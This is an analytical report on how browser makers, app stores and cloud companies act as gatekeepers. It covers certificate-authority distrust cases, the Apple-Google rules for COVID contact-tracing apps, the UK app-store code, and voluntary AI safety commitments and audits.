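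| 2025: in steps to 47 days | 25 yes, 0 no, 5 abstentions | 4 yes, 0 no | Passed |

Opponents in 2019 said that their customers did not want shorter certificate lifetimes. The issuer Entrust Datacard objected that nobody had produced a full security analysis and that 81% of the customers who responded to a DigiCert survey opposed the proposal (Bailey, 2019, in *Ballot SC22*). Because 70% of them used no automation to replace certificates, shorter lifetimes meant more work by hand. A message quoted in Sleevi (2019, in *Ballot SC22*) cited the same survey as evidence of "how dysfunctional many enterprise customers remain". Opera voted yes, although its representative thought that the change would be "vastly unpopular" with website operators and that a better survey would add little (Josefowitz, 2019, in *Ballot SC22*).

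Apple settled the matter in February 2020 by announcing at a Forum meeting that its devices and its Safari browser would reject any certificate issued on or after 1 September that lasted more than 398 days. Entrust's *Apple announces 398 day maximum certificate lifetime* (2020) warned that Apple might also stop trusting the issuer's root certificate, on which all its other certificates depend. *Upcoming limits on trusted certificates* (Santoni, 2020) records a May exchange in which two issuers urged Apple to put this penalty in writing. Beattie remarked that otherwise some people might wonder whether the announcement was official.

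One company could overrule the vote because a website normally uses the same certificate for all its visitors. An issuer could still have sold two-year certificates for other browsers, but few website owners would buy one that produced an error on every iPhone. By September, Infosecurity Magazine's *TLS Certificates Now Have 398 Day Lifespans* described 398 days as the limit for all publicly trusted certificates. The 398-day figure also appeared in the Forum's own guidelines on extended validation. CA/Browser Forum (2026) discusses a proposal to delete it from them, as it had become out of date.

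The 2025 vote made it out of date. Wilson proposed the new schedule in January of that year, with the support of Google, Mozilla and the issuer Sectigo, and it took effect on 16 May (Zacharopoulos, 2025, *Results of Review Period*). The maximum certificate lifetime is now 200 days, and it falls to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and to 47 days on 15 March 2029. Issuers stay slightly below the limit. SSL.com, for example, has issued 198-day certificates since 11 March 2026, according to its *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020*.

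Six issuers that had voted no in 2019 now voted for a far stricter rule: Certum, D-TRUST, GlobalSign, GoDaddy, Izenpe and SwissSign. Another three, including Entrust, abstained. Apple's decision in 2020 had shown them that a no vote would not preserve long certificates, which probably weakened the opposition. But automation had also improved, and the schedule gave everybody four years' notice. The vote is therefore hard to interpret. For example, the Greek issuer HARICA, where Zacharopoulos works, acknowledged in February 2025 that 90-day certificates had worked well for most website owners for years. It said then that it did not support 47 days, but it voted yes in April.

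### Entrust, 2024

In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, one of the oldest issuers. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites a six-year pattern of compliance failures, unkept promises of improvement, and a lack of measurable progress after incidents that Entrust had publicly reported. The announcement mentions no attack or victim. Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024* reproduces a statement in which Entrust's chief executive, Todd Wilkinson, told customers that there had been "no security implications".

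Wilkinson may have been right that nobody was harmed, but Google was enforcing a process standard. According to DigiCert (2024), a competitor of Entrust, browser makers expect an issuer that makes a mistake to explain what happened, revoke the faulty certificates and help other issuers learn from the error. An issuer that repeatedly fails to do this after minor mistakes gives little reason to expect better after a serious one. Google was not alone in its complaints. Hours before its announcement, *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) described persistent problems since 2020 that had put Entrust in trouble with Mozilla and other keepers of trusted lists.

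Google withdrew trust from Entrust more gently than it had from Symantec. Chrome would reject only Entrust certificates issued after 11 November 2024, so a website could keep its existing certificate until it expired, and could renew with Entrust just before the deadline. Organisations that used Entrust certificates on internal networks could override the block. Google postponed the start by several days to match the release of Chrome 131.

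Public logs made this method possible. An issuer can write a false start date on a certificate, and the 2019 proposal noted that members of the Forum had done so more than once to evade date-based rules. Chrome now uses the log's timestamp, which the issuer does not write.

Google's decision did not apply to Chrome on iPhones, where Apple's policies prevent the browser from using its own list of issuers. Entrust also kept its seat in the Forum, which is separate from a place on Chrome's list, and abstained in the 2025 vote.

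### Why issuers comply

Browser makers can prove many violations from public evidence. Software can read a certificate's lifetime and detect a missing timestamp, and outsiders can use the logs to repeat a search like Google's in 2015. Symantec disputed how many certificates were faulty, but it had admitted to the first 127. Even in Entrust's case, which involved a process standard, the evidence came from incident reports that anybody could read. Few safety rules are this easy to check. To compare jailbreaks of AI models, for instance, people first need to agree on a scale of severity.

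Because there are so few browser makers, a certificate issuer they refuse has no real alternative. AppViewX, which sells certificate management software and may have an interest in the subject, puts the combined desktop share of the four browser makers that voted in 2025 at over 95%. The exact figure hardly matters, since Apple's share alone was enough for it to impose the 398-day limit.

Acting alone is still risky for a browser maker. Google noted in its 2017 proposal that if only one browser rejects an issuer, users often blame the browser for the errors they see. Markham was wary of acting before Google, because Mozilla would then be "leading on compatibility risk" and he would need wider approval within the organisation. When browser makers act at about the same time, a website that fails in one browser will soon fail in the others, so users gain nothing by switching.

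Withdrawing trust in phases reduces the harm to website owners. Abruptly removing Symantec in 2017 would have broken many thousands of sites, and Google feared that a flood of warnings would teach people to ignore them. Google instead spread the disruption over more than a year, though owners still had to replace some certificates before they expired. With Entrust, owners could choose another issuer at their next renewal. That withdrawal worked much like an admission condition because it applied only to certificates that had not yet been issued.

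Website owners can also switch issuers fairly easily. Certificates from different issuers do the same job in a browser, and a visitor is unlikely to notice the change. Owners of Symantec certificates could switch to any trusted issuer or get a free replacement from DigiCert. Switching was harder for some because old devices recognise only certain long-established issuers, several of which Symantec owned.

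### The cost to small sites

Website owners who had done nothing wrong still had work to do. In 2017, a developer with a single site told Google that its gradual plan was not gradual for him, because his site would break on one particular day. He asked for increasingly serious warnings. Sleevi replied that Google had considered this, but that people would have kept sending private information over connections that relied on doubtful certificates. Another participant was still angry that Google had earlier removed StartCom, an issuer that he said had charged a tenth of what large American companies did. He accused Google of punishing innocent bystanders and of fussing over procedure while many banks ran sites with no encryption.

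Google responded to such complaints by moving the dates. It also added alerts to Chrome's developer tools about six months before Chrome began rejecting the certificates. The alerts helped site owners who used the tools, but less than two weeks before Chrome 66, Google was still warning others in *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) that their sites would stop working.

Browser makers mainly answer concerns about the extra work of shorter certificate lifetimes by pointing to automation. Software can request and install certificates automatically, so a site that uses it needs little extra work to renew every 47 days. The burden is heavier for organisations with equipment that cannot renew its own certificates. HARICA expected the number of certificates to double at each step, up to eight times the present volume, and said that issuers would pass some of the cost on to customers. It also doubted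 the benefit, comparing the plan to making everyone replace their passport each year because a few people change their names, and asked how many domains change owners in a year.

Wilson's other arguments for the proposal included quicker recovery from issuers' mistakes and from weaknesses in encryption methods. HARICA replied that an issuer that checks domains badly will keep doing so every 47 days, and that revocation deals with faulty certificates faster than expiry. The objection is fair if revocation works, which the browser makers dispute.

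### Power without appeal

Symantec complained that Google had "singled out" one company when all major issuers had made mistakes, according to eWeek's *Google threatens to distrust Symantec SSL TLS certificates*. Symantec had no independent body to take the complaint to. Google had invited public comment on its proposal through its usual process for changing web features, in which designated reviewers approve the result. In July 2017 it skipped the approval and called the matter a "product-level decision". Google had changed the timetable because of the comments, but it made the final decision alone.

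Chrome's present policy also gives Google wide discretion. An issuer's value to Chrome's users must exceed the risk of keeping it on the list, and Google judges both. Google argues that an issuer's failure can endanger everybody on the web, and that emergencies may leave no time for consultation. In 2017, Google was more open about its decisions about issuers than some other browser makers were. It observed that year that neither Microsoft nor Apple communicated publicly about such decisions before carrying them out. Mozilla held its discussions in public.

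Google also had a possible commercial motive, because it was starting its own certificate business. A user raised this in sahsanu's *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* thread on the Let's Encrypt forum, and another replied that Symantec's failure to follow the Baseline Requirements was the more likely explanation. Mozilla's position supports that reply, since it had wanted to reject the older Symantec certificates more than four months before Google did. *Symantec Legacy PKI*, a page from Chromium, the project behind Chrome, describes the decision as a consensus among browser makers. Such a consensus gives some protection against one company's self-interest, but less to an issuer that thinks all the browser makers are wrong.

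## Apple, Google and COVID-19 contact-tracing apps

In 2020 Apple and Google enforced a privacy standard on national governments that wanted phone apps to warn people who had been near someone with COVID-19. These apps depended on Bluetooth, the short-range radio in smartphones, and the two companies gave full use of it only to apps that met their terms. Britain built an app that did not meet the terms and abandoned it about six weeks after its first public trial began. France kept its app, which also did not meet them.

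### Where to match contacts

Health workers trace contacts by interviewing infected people and then calling those they have met. The work is slow, and nobody can name a stranger from the train. Google and Apple's *Exposure Notifications Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) explains how phones can help:

1. Each phone regularly broadcasts a random number, which changes every 10 to 20 minutes to make the owner harder to track.
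2. Other phones nearby receive the number and store it.
3. The strength of the signal gives a rough idea of distance. It is only rough because the signal also varies with how people hold their phones.
4. If a user tests positive, the system alerts people whose phones were close enough for long enough. The health authority sets the thresholds.

Governments had to choose whether to identify an infected person's contacts on a central server or on users' phones. In a centralised design, the infected user's phone uploads its record of contacts to a government server, which works out whom to alert. In a decentralised design, the phone uploads only the keys that generated the numbers it has broadcast. Every other phone downloads these keys at least once a day and checks them against its own records, so the server never receives a record of who met whom.

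The public-health case for a central server is that it helps epidemiologists as well as individuals. NHSX, the British health service's digital unit, chose this design, and the first version of the app let the government see an anonymised map of how the virus was spreading. In *Witness Statement of Matthew Gould* (2025), Gould, who ran NHSX, told the UK's COVID-19 inquiry that the anonymised data would have been "of enormous value" in following the virus and judging which policies worked.

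The privacy objection to a centralised design is that a record of who met whom also reveals people's friendships, affairs and political meetings. NHSX relied mainly on anonymisation to protect users, but someone who can match part of a pattern of meetings to other information can identify people even without their names. A government might also find new uses for the data later. A decentralised design has no central record of meetings to misuse.

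### The Bluetooth restriction and the terms

A contact-tracing app has to work while the phone is locked in a pocket. Apple limited what ordinary iPhone apps could do with Bluetooth in the background, a restriction that MacRumors' *UK Pursues Centralized Coronavirus Contact Tracing App, Rejects Apple-Google Solution* (2020) describes as a privacy protection. The British government told a parliamentary committee in a letter that the restriction made it difficult for its app to detect other users. Any other iPhone app that didn't follow Apple and Google's rules would have the same problem.

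Apple and Google announced a joint contact-tracing system on 10 April 2020 and released it on 20 May as the exposure notification interface, a set of operating-system functions that approved apps could use. It ran in the background on both iPhones and Android phones and matched contacts on the phone itself. More than 20 countries had access at launch, according to MacRumors' *Apple and Google Launch COVID-19 Exposure Notification API* (2020).

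The companies published separate but similar terms, in Apple's *Exposure Notification Addendum* and in Google (2020). They required the following:

- **Government backing.** A government body had to publish or endorse the app, normally with a limit of one per country.
- **Consent.** Users had to agree to any use of their data, and the app could not demand personal data in exchange for alerts.
- **No location data.** The app could not use the phone's location functions.
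- **One purpose.** The app could use data only for the response to COVID-19. Google specifically ruled out law enforcement and the policing of quarantine.
- **No advertising.** The app could not carry advertisements or collect the identifier that advertisers use to recognise a phone.
- **Limits on combining data.** The app could not link its data to data from another app without the user's consent. Apple also required its own agreement.

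Google's terms also ruled out a centralised design. They barred health authorities from collecting the random numbers that phones exchanged, except for the keys of infected users who consented. A central server cannot match contacts without the numbers that an infected person's phone received from other phones.

A government could still put a contact-tracing app in the stores without using the interface. VentureBeat's *Apple and Google prohibit location tracking in new contact tracing guidelines* reported that existing apps could continue. In a letter to American state attorneys general, Apple (2020) listed seven such apps intended for use in the United States. One used location data with the user's permission, and Apple rejected it only when its developer added advertisements and a charge to remove them. The developer removed both a week later, and Apple approved the app the same day. However,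 Apple did not let these apps use Bluetooth in the background. For an app that had to detect other phones while the user's phone was in a pocket, this restriction could be nearly as damaging as exclusion from the store.

### Britain's trial and change of design

NHSX began work in March 2020, before Apple and Google had announced anything. Its engineers got around the restriction by having the app wake up whenever the iPhone detected another device running the same software. MacRumors reported that NHSX said this worked "sufficiently well".

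The trial on the Isle of Wight, off England's south coast, started on 4 May. The BBC's *Coronavirus* (2020) put downloads at about 60,000 on an island of 140,000 people, though it cautioned about the count. The rate at which infected people passed on the virus fell significantly during the trial. Gould thinks it is impossible to know whether the app caused this, because the island was also getting more testing and its residents knew they were taking part in an experiment.

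The well-known detection rates came from tests separate from the islanders' trial of the app. Gould says the trial was meant to show how people would use the app, and that NHSX measured its accuracy in controlled tests. A second team began building a version on the Apple and Google interface on 6 May, and NHSX then tested the two against each other. According to The Independent, officials said the NHSX app detected 75% of contacts on Android phones and 4% on iPhones, compared with 99% on both for the companies' model.

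The 4% figure may describe the worst conditions, such as locked phones. In WiredGov's fuller account of the tests, Android phones detected over 70% of contacts in every case and iPhones detected up to 70% in some. The UK government's *Next phase of NHS coronavirus (COVID-19) app announced* gives no percentages. Digital Health's *NHSX ‘knew contact-tracing app wouldn’t work on iPhones in April’* repeats the figures but describes them as the share of nearby iPhones and Android phones that the app registered, rather than the share of contacts that each kind of phone picked up. Gould and Bailie's (2020) internal briefing, *NHS COVID 19 App*, supports the general picture. They told ministers on 15 June that the NHSX version was catching "only a small proportion" of contacts on Apple phones while the other version caught almost every one.

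Neither version was ready for national use. The companies' interface did not yet estimate distance well enough, so the app could have alerted people who had never been close to an infected person. But officials expected to be able to improve it, and a statement to the UK COVID-19 Inquiry (2025) confirms that they advised stopping work on the centralised app. The government announced the change on 18 June. The Press Association's *Covid-19 contact tracing app switched to Apple-Google model* (2020) reported that the health secretary, Matt Hancock, blamed Apple's software.

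NHSX had other problems too. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2020) blamed the delays partly on NHSX's desire for data, disputes between agencies and a glitchy trial. But the app worked tolerably on Android, so Apple's restriction is the most likely explanation for most of the gap on iPhones. The companies did not win the argument about privacy. Gould says the government switched because the other version was more accurate, and that privacy was secondary.

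### Germany switches and France does not

Germany had also planned a central server but dropped the plan in late April 2020, before the interface was available. By then, researchers and digital-rights groups had criticised the plan and Apple had refused to relax its restriction. Germany's decentralised Corona-Warn-App launched on 16 June and had more than 10 million downloads within a week.

France released its centralised app, StopCovid, on 2 June. Its digital minister, Cédric O, had publicly asked Apple to lift the Bluetooth restriction and presented the app as a matter of national sovereignty. He met Gould on 25 May to discuss the two countries' apps. On 23 June O announced that StopCovid had about 1.9 million downloads and had alerted 14 people.

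Germany's larger population cannot explain a gap this large, but the app's design may not explain it either. Infections were low in France that June, so the app had few contacts to warn. France relaunched it as TousAntiCovid in October, still with a central server, and it had passed 10 million downloads by early 2021, so the design did not prevent wide adoption. However, download counts don't measure how well the app detected contacts, and its iPhone users still depended on workarounds.

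France had avoided the companies' terms, which applied only to apps that used their interface, by not using it. It could keep its server and stay in the app stores, but it had to accept the limits on Bluetooth, which British officials had judged unacceptable.

### The blocked update of April 2021

On 24 September 2020, England and Wales launched an app built on the interface. Users could also scan a barcode when they arrived at a pub or restaurant. The list of visits stayed on the phone, which checked it against a list of places where local authorities had found outbreaks.

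LBC's *NHS Covid-19 app update which breaks Apple and Google rules delayed* (2021) reports that an update to the NHS COVID-19 app was due on 8 April 2021, shortly before pub gardens were to reopen. The update would have asked users who tested positive for permission to upload their list of places visited, so that the health service could warn other people who had been there. ITPro's *Apple and Google block NHS COVID-19 app update* explains that the companies blocked it because their rules banned apps from sharing location data with a health authority. MacRumors' *Apple Blocks Update to UK NHS Contact Tracing App for Breaking Location* (2021) quotes a statement in which the health department said only that it had delayed the function.

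The old version stayed in the stores. The case shows that a store's conditions for admitting an app can bind the developer long afterward, because the developer needs approval for each update. A government that had accepted the terms in 2020 could not revise its policy in 2021 without the companies' agreement.

### What the app achieved

*The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) estimated the app's effect from launch to the end of 2020 in two ways. One used a model based on the 1.7 million alerts sent, the 6% of alerted people who later tested positive, how soon the alerts arrived, how well people quarantined and how many others they would have infected. The model estimated that the app averted 284,000 cases, with a range of 108,000 to 450,000.

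The other analysis compared neighbouring local authorities with similar case numbers before the launch, to see whether those with more app users later had fewer cases. It gave an estimate of 594,000 cases averted, with a range of 317,000 to 914,000, in a period when about 1.9 million cases occurred. The comparison may overstate the effect if places with many app users were also more careful in other ways, while the model leaves out any extra caution that the app encouraged. Wymant and colleagues thought the true number most likely lay between the two estimates.

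*Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) used an adapted version of the model and estimated that the app averted about 1 million cases (450,000 to 1.4 million) and 9,600 deaths (4,600 to 13,000) over its whole first year. These estimates depend heavily on how people behaved after an alert, which the app could not observe. The central estimate assumes that they cut their risky contacts by 60% until mid-May 2021 and by 40% after that. Some of the researchers had a stake in the result. Christophe Fraser, who worked on both studies, told the UK COVID-19 Inquiry (2025) that he had proposed the digital tracing programme and contributed to its design, and Daphne Tsallis worked for Zühlke Engineering, which had helped to build the first app.

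In October 2020 the health service lowered the threshold for an alert, a change that came close to an experiment. The number of alerts per infected user rose by a factor of 2.9, and the estimated number of cases averted rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. If the app had no effect, the estimates probably would not have followed its settings so closely, although the model would produce some of this pattern anyway because it multiplies by the number of alerts.

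These studies compare the app with having no app, so they cannot show whether a centralised app with the same access to Bluetooth would have done better or worse. The interface also did not guarantee a large effect. *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app* (Sun, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) estimated that Canada's app, which also used the interface, averted about 6,300 to 10,900 cases in six provinces between March and July 2021.

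The privacy standard also made the app harder to evaluate. Kendall and colleagues cite the "anonymised, aggregated and minimal" data as a limitation, and Apple and Google had to approve what the app collected. More detailed data was part of what NHSX had feared losing.

### Who should decide

Critics object that two companies overruled elected governments on a question of public policy. How much privacy to give up for better control of an epidemic is a political choice, and ministers who make it badly can lose their jobs or lose in court. Apple and Google faced no such check. An official accepted Google's terms by clicking a button, and a government that disagreed had no more right of appeal than Symantec had. The companies also deferred to governments only on some questions. Apple told the attorneys general that public authorities were best placed to decide when the apps were no longer needed,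 but did not apply that view to what data the apps should collect.

Defenders of the companies reply that a central design invited surveillance, and that Apple and Google distribute the same software worldwide. If the companies had let apps that send data to a government server use Bluetooth in the background, they would have had to either allow this for governments with no independent courts or decide which governments to trust. The surveillance risk was real. An NHSX paper from March 2020, which Gould quotes, noted that authoritarian regimes were using satellite positioning to enforce isolation. Singapore, which had a centralised app, assured users that it would use their data only for contact tracing, then acknowledged in January 2021 that the police could obtain it for criminal investigations. Users don't have to rely on such a promise if their phones never send contact records to a server.

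The companies also argued that privacy would help the health authorities, because more people would install an app they trusted. That is plausible, but trust was not the only factor. In England and Wales, active users rose to 18 million in July 2021 after the government required people to leave contact details at some venues, which the app made convenient.

The surveillance argument is a good defence of the decentralised design as a worldwide default, but a weaker defence of the block in 2021. In that case, a democratic government with an independent data regulator wanted to ask infected people for a list of places they had chosen to record, and those people could have refused. Apple and Google had little to lose by refusing either request, since no government was likely to tell its citizens to give up their phones, and a tracking scandal could have hurt both companies. Refusing served both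 their commercial interest and their users' privacy, while the public would have suffered most of the harm if the refusal was a mistake.

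## Voluntary codes that app stores and cloud companies have signed

Apple and Google wrote the terms for contact-tracing apps, and the British government eventually accepted them. In December 2022 the government published a security and privacy code and asked app stores to apply it to the apps they carry. Since 2023 Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft have signed voluntary commitments on AI. These mostly concern models that the signatories build themselves, whereas the British code is for companies that distribute software. A company could therefore keep all its AI commitments and still host a dangerous model or list a dangerous app that someone else made.

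### The British code for app stores

The UK government's *Code of practice for app store operators and app developers (updated)* (2023) has eight principles. Its main requirements are:

1. **Admission.** A store publishes its security and privacy requirements, checks apps and updates against them before approval, and takes down a clearly malicious app within 48 hours.
2. **A baseline for apps.** Developers use standard encryption, and an app's main function still works if the user refuses optional permissions.
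3. **Reports of flaws.** Every app has a private way for people to report security flaws, and the store checks that it does.
4. **Updates.** Developers fix security flaws, and stores contact the developer of any app that has gone two years without an update.
5. **Information for users.** Stores show where an app keeps people's data, who can see it and why.
6. **Guidance.** Stores point developers to the code before they submit an app.
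7. **Feedback.** A store that rejects an app explains what would have to change.
8. **Data breaches.** A store that learns of a breach of personal data in an app tells the developer.

The first principle makes meeting the second a condition of admission to the app store, so the baseline can bind developers who never agreed to the code. Some of the baseline is mandatory for everyone because data protection law already requires it.

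The code has no list of signatories. In a press release that December, the UK government named Apple, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Samsung among the companies it would work with, which does not mean they had agreed to anything. The government had consulted on the plan earlier in the year. Its *Government response to the call for views on app security and privacy* (2022) reports that 31 of the 40 people and organisations who answered the question supported work on making the code compulsory, and two opposed it. One respondent warned that stores and developers could ignore a voluntary scheme without any real consequence.

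### What the government found when it checked

Officials gave stores and developers nine months to comply, and in May 2023 they asked the stores for written progress reports. Although the government had promised to keep these reports confidential, a legal commentary on LexBlog advised stores to write them cautiously, in case they revealed breaches of existing law to a government that was considering new legislation. In a brief published summary, the government reported that stores had made progress but that several had met barriers or found parts of the code unclear. It didn't name the stores or say which requirements they had missed.

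In October 2023 the government revised the code and extended the deadline by nine months. It also weakened at least one requirement. The 2022 version said stores "shall" make an app unavailable if it had not been updated for two years and its developer did not reply within 30 days, but the revised version says they "should consider" doing so. There is a reasonable case for the change, since the government had already acknowledged that many apps are hobby projects with limited functions and don't need frequent updates. According to techUK's *DSIT publishes updates to Code of Practice for App Store Operators*, developers also gained a right of appeal against removal, and the new deadline was 30 June 2024.

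The best public evidence of the code's effect is the *App developer survey* (2024), commissioned by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which covered 600 developers in October and November 2023. Only 16% had heard of the code. About a third of those (32 developers, or roughly 5% of the whole sample) had heard of it from an app store. The sixth principle makes stores responsible for telling developers about the code before they submit an app, so most stores either had not started or had done it in a way that few developers noticed. However, the stores still had more than seven months until the extended deadline, and some of the developers made custom software that never goes through a store.

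Many developers who didn't know about the code were doing much of what it required. For several of the principles, more than 80% said their practices matched the code for all their apps; for others, 50% to 60% did. Developers described their own practices, and nobody tested these claims. Those who knew of the code were more likely to have formal plans for some of the practices, but they also tended to work for larger companies, which may explain the difference.

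The survey also suggests that a store's own rules matter more to developers than a government's code does because stores decide whether an app gets published. Twelve respondents gave this reason for valuing the stores' guidance more. About 44% followed store guidelines when they built apps. On average, developers reported that stores had rejected 5% of their apps on security or privacy grounds.

Cost doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Among developers who knew the code and could estimate the cost of changing their processes, the median estimate was £500 and the most common was zero, though a few large estimates raised the average to £18,882. More than half of those who knew the code could not give a figure.

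The UK government said that after June 2024 it would review how well stores and developers were complying with the code and recommend next steps to a minister. As of June 2026, its policy page, *App security and privacy* (2022), mentioned no such review, and the public still cannot tell which stores follow the code. The page was last updated in December 2024, when officials added the developer survey and other research. In *UK-Australia app cyber security* (2025), a joint statement from October, the two governments still called the British code voluntary and announced that Australia had modelled its own on it.

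In 2026, Apple and Google also made commitments to Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA's *Improving the way Apple and Google deliver app store services* (2026) describes commitments to review apps fairly and objectively. The companies were to implement them on 1 April, and the CMA said it would follow up on delivery. The commitments limit how a store may refuse an app but do not oblige it to refuse unsafe ones. They were also less voluntary than the security code, because the CMA had already raised concerns about the companies' stores.

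### What the companies signed on AI

In July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had accepted eight voluntary commitments on AI. Eight more companies joined that September. Apple joined in July 2024, after announcing its Apple Intelligence features. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. So did Samsung, which runs a smaller app store, but Apple did not.

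| Agreement | Amazon | Apple | Google | Microsoft | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | July 2023 | July 2024 | July 2023 | July 2023 | Testing, security and public trust |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Risk management, accountability and transparency |
| White House accord, at its signing on 29 September 2026 | No | No | Yes | No | Internal controls, audits and board oversight |

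The White House commitments of 2023 mainly apply to companies that develop models. The signatories agreed to red-team their models, which means having people try to make them misbehave, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who find flaws, mark AI-generated audio and images, and publish their models' abilities and limits. Finally, they agreed to research risks to society and support work on problems such as climate change.

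None of this covers what Amazon should require of another company's model before listing it on Bedrock, or what Apple should require of a chatbot before admitting it to the App Store. Some of the duties could be read more broadly. A promise to protect children, for example, might apply to a store as well as a model, but the text includes no explanation of what a store would have to do.

In 2024, a narrower set of White House commitments covered sexual images made or shared without consent and came closer to regulating distribution. Meta and Microsoft had different duties based on the platforms they run, because such images spread through those platforms.

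### Scoring the White House commitments

The commitments the White House announced in July 2023 called for some outside oversight but did not detail who would audit the companies or hold them accountable (O'Brien and Miller, 2023). In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and other academics (2025) tried to check compliance from the outside by scoring all 16 signatories.

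The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the original text. A company got a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the phrase described. The evidence ran to the end of 2024 and excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole group settled the rest.

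The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI had the highest score, 83.3%, and Apple the lowest, 13.3%. The results for the four companies that run the main app stores and clouds were:

| Commitment | Amazon | Apple | Google | Microsoft | Average of all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 33% | 0% | 67% | 33% | 35% |
| Information sharing | 75% | 25% | 75% | 75% | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 33% | 0% | 33% | 67% | 23% |
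| Rewards for reporting flaws | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated content | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Public reporting | 86% | 14% | 86% | 71% | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 55% |
| Work on society's challenges | 33% | 0% | 67% | 67% | 35% |
| **All 30 indicators** | **66.7%** | **13.3%** | **76.7%** | **73.3%** | **53.3%** |

The security of model weights was the weakest area by either of the averages the paper gives, 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. The two differ because the software company Palantir is counted as 0% in the summary and 100% in the results. Red-teaming, rewards for reporting flaws and work on society's challenges were the next weakest, at about 35%.

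Apple earned four points out of 30. Every company earned two of these, one for reporting what its models can do and one for belonging to a government-backed consortium on AI safety. Apple's other two points were for AI safety research and for privacy. Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff for evidence, while most of the others had signed over 15 months before it. But among the companies with audio or image models, only Apple earned no points for marking AI-generated content.

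Companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, compared with 44.6% for those that signed that September. Wang and colleagues doubt that the two extra months explain the gap and suggest that the first group's business already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores partly reflect which companies were invited first, and they are not proof that signing changed any company's behavior.

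### What public evidence can miss

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its commitment, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company might have an excellent programme for catching employees who try to steal model weights and keep it private, since a detailed description would help someone steal them. The low score for weight security is therefore better evidence of bad disclosure than of bad practice, especially since for each of the three indicators at least one company published enough to earn the point.

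The method can also give companies too much credit. Many companies got full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images because they had no models that produced either. Among the eight companies with such models, the average was 83.9%, still the highest for any commitment. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

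The companies' descriptions of their own compliance were not always reliable. Salesforce, a business software company, cited a programme that rewards people who find security flaws, but did not specify that it covered the company's AI systems. The researchers therefore did not award the point, although anyone relying on Salesforce's statement would have counted the commitment as met.

The study's main weakness as evidence about gatekeepers is that the commitments barely cover gatekeeping. None of its indicators measures how a company reviews apps or chooses models for its catalogue. Apple's score of 13.3% therefore shows very little about how strictly it runs the App Store, where it applies its own rules to apps that make AI images. Google's 76.7% gives no assurance about other companies' models on its cloud.

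Wang and colleagues criticise the White House for giving much the same duties to companies with very different businesses. Some signatories promised to guard model weights even though they mostly don't develop models. Wang and colleagues recommend commitments that are written for a particular role in the supply of AI, state precisely what counts as compliance, and are backed by regular public reports. The British code already assigns separate duties to stores and developers, and many of its requirements are precise, but there are no regular public reports.

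### Certificates for managing AI

Cloud companies can also hire an outside auditor to certify that they manage AI according to ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. The standard requires an organisation to have a policy, people responsible for it, a procedure for assessing risks and effects on people, and a way to find and correct its own failures. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold certificates that cover some of their AI services. Amazon's covers Bedrock, its model catalogue.

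The auditor checks that the company has these procedures and follows them, mostly by reading records and interviewing staff. This gives a customer more assurance than a signed list of commitments, because someone outside the company has checked compliance. But ISO/IEC 42001 is a process standard, so it sets no limit on how often a model may give dangerous answers, and the auditor does not try to jailbreak the model.

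The certificate is even less informative about models made by other companies. Suppose a cloud company offers two outside models, one that its developer tested for months and one that its developer barely tested. The same certificate can cover the service that offers both, as long as the cloud company assesses each model under its own procedure and records the result. The auditor has examined how the cloud company runs its service, not the developers' decisions that made one model safer than the other.

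### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement for companies that develop and deploy the most advanced models. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* gives its four points:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and prevents them from breaking into computer systems.
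2. **An internal team.** Staff with the authority to do so check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent of the company assesses the safeguards.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee the process and receive the reviewers' reports.

The signatories were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president. Google was the only one of the three largest cloud companies to sign that day, and the only signatory that runs one of the two main phone app stores. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign.

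Their absence is not good evidence that Amazon or Microsoft objects to outside checks. Microsoft attended a meeting in August to review a separate voluntary plan for vetting advanced models before release, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The White House intended to share the plan's details only with potential participants, so outsiders would have even less to check than Wang and colleagues did.

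The accord is more specific about oversight than the 2023 commitments. It requires an outside auditor and specifies who in the company must act on the findings. However, the auditor reports to the company's own directors, and the agreement is not legally enforceable. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the signatories as accepting that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

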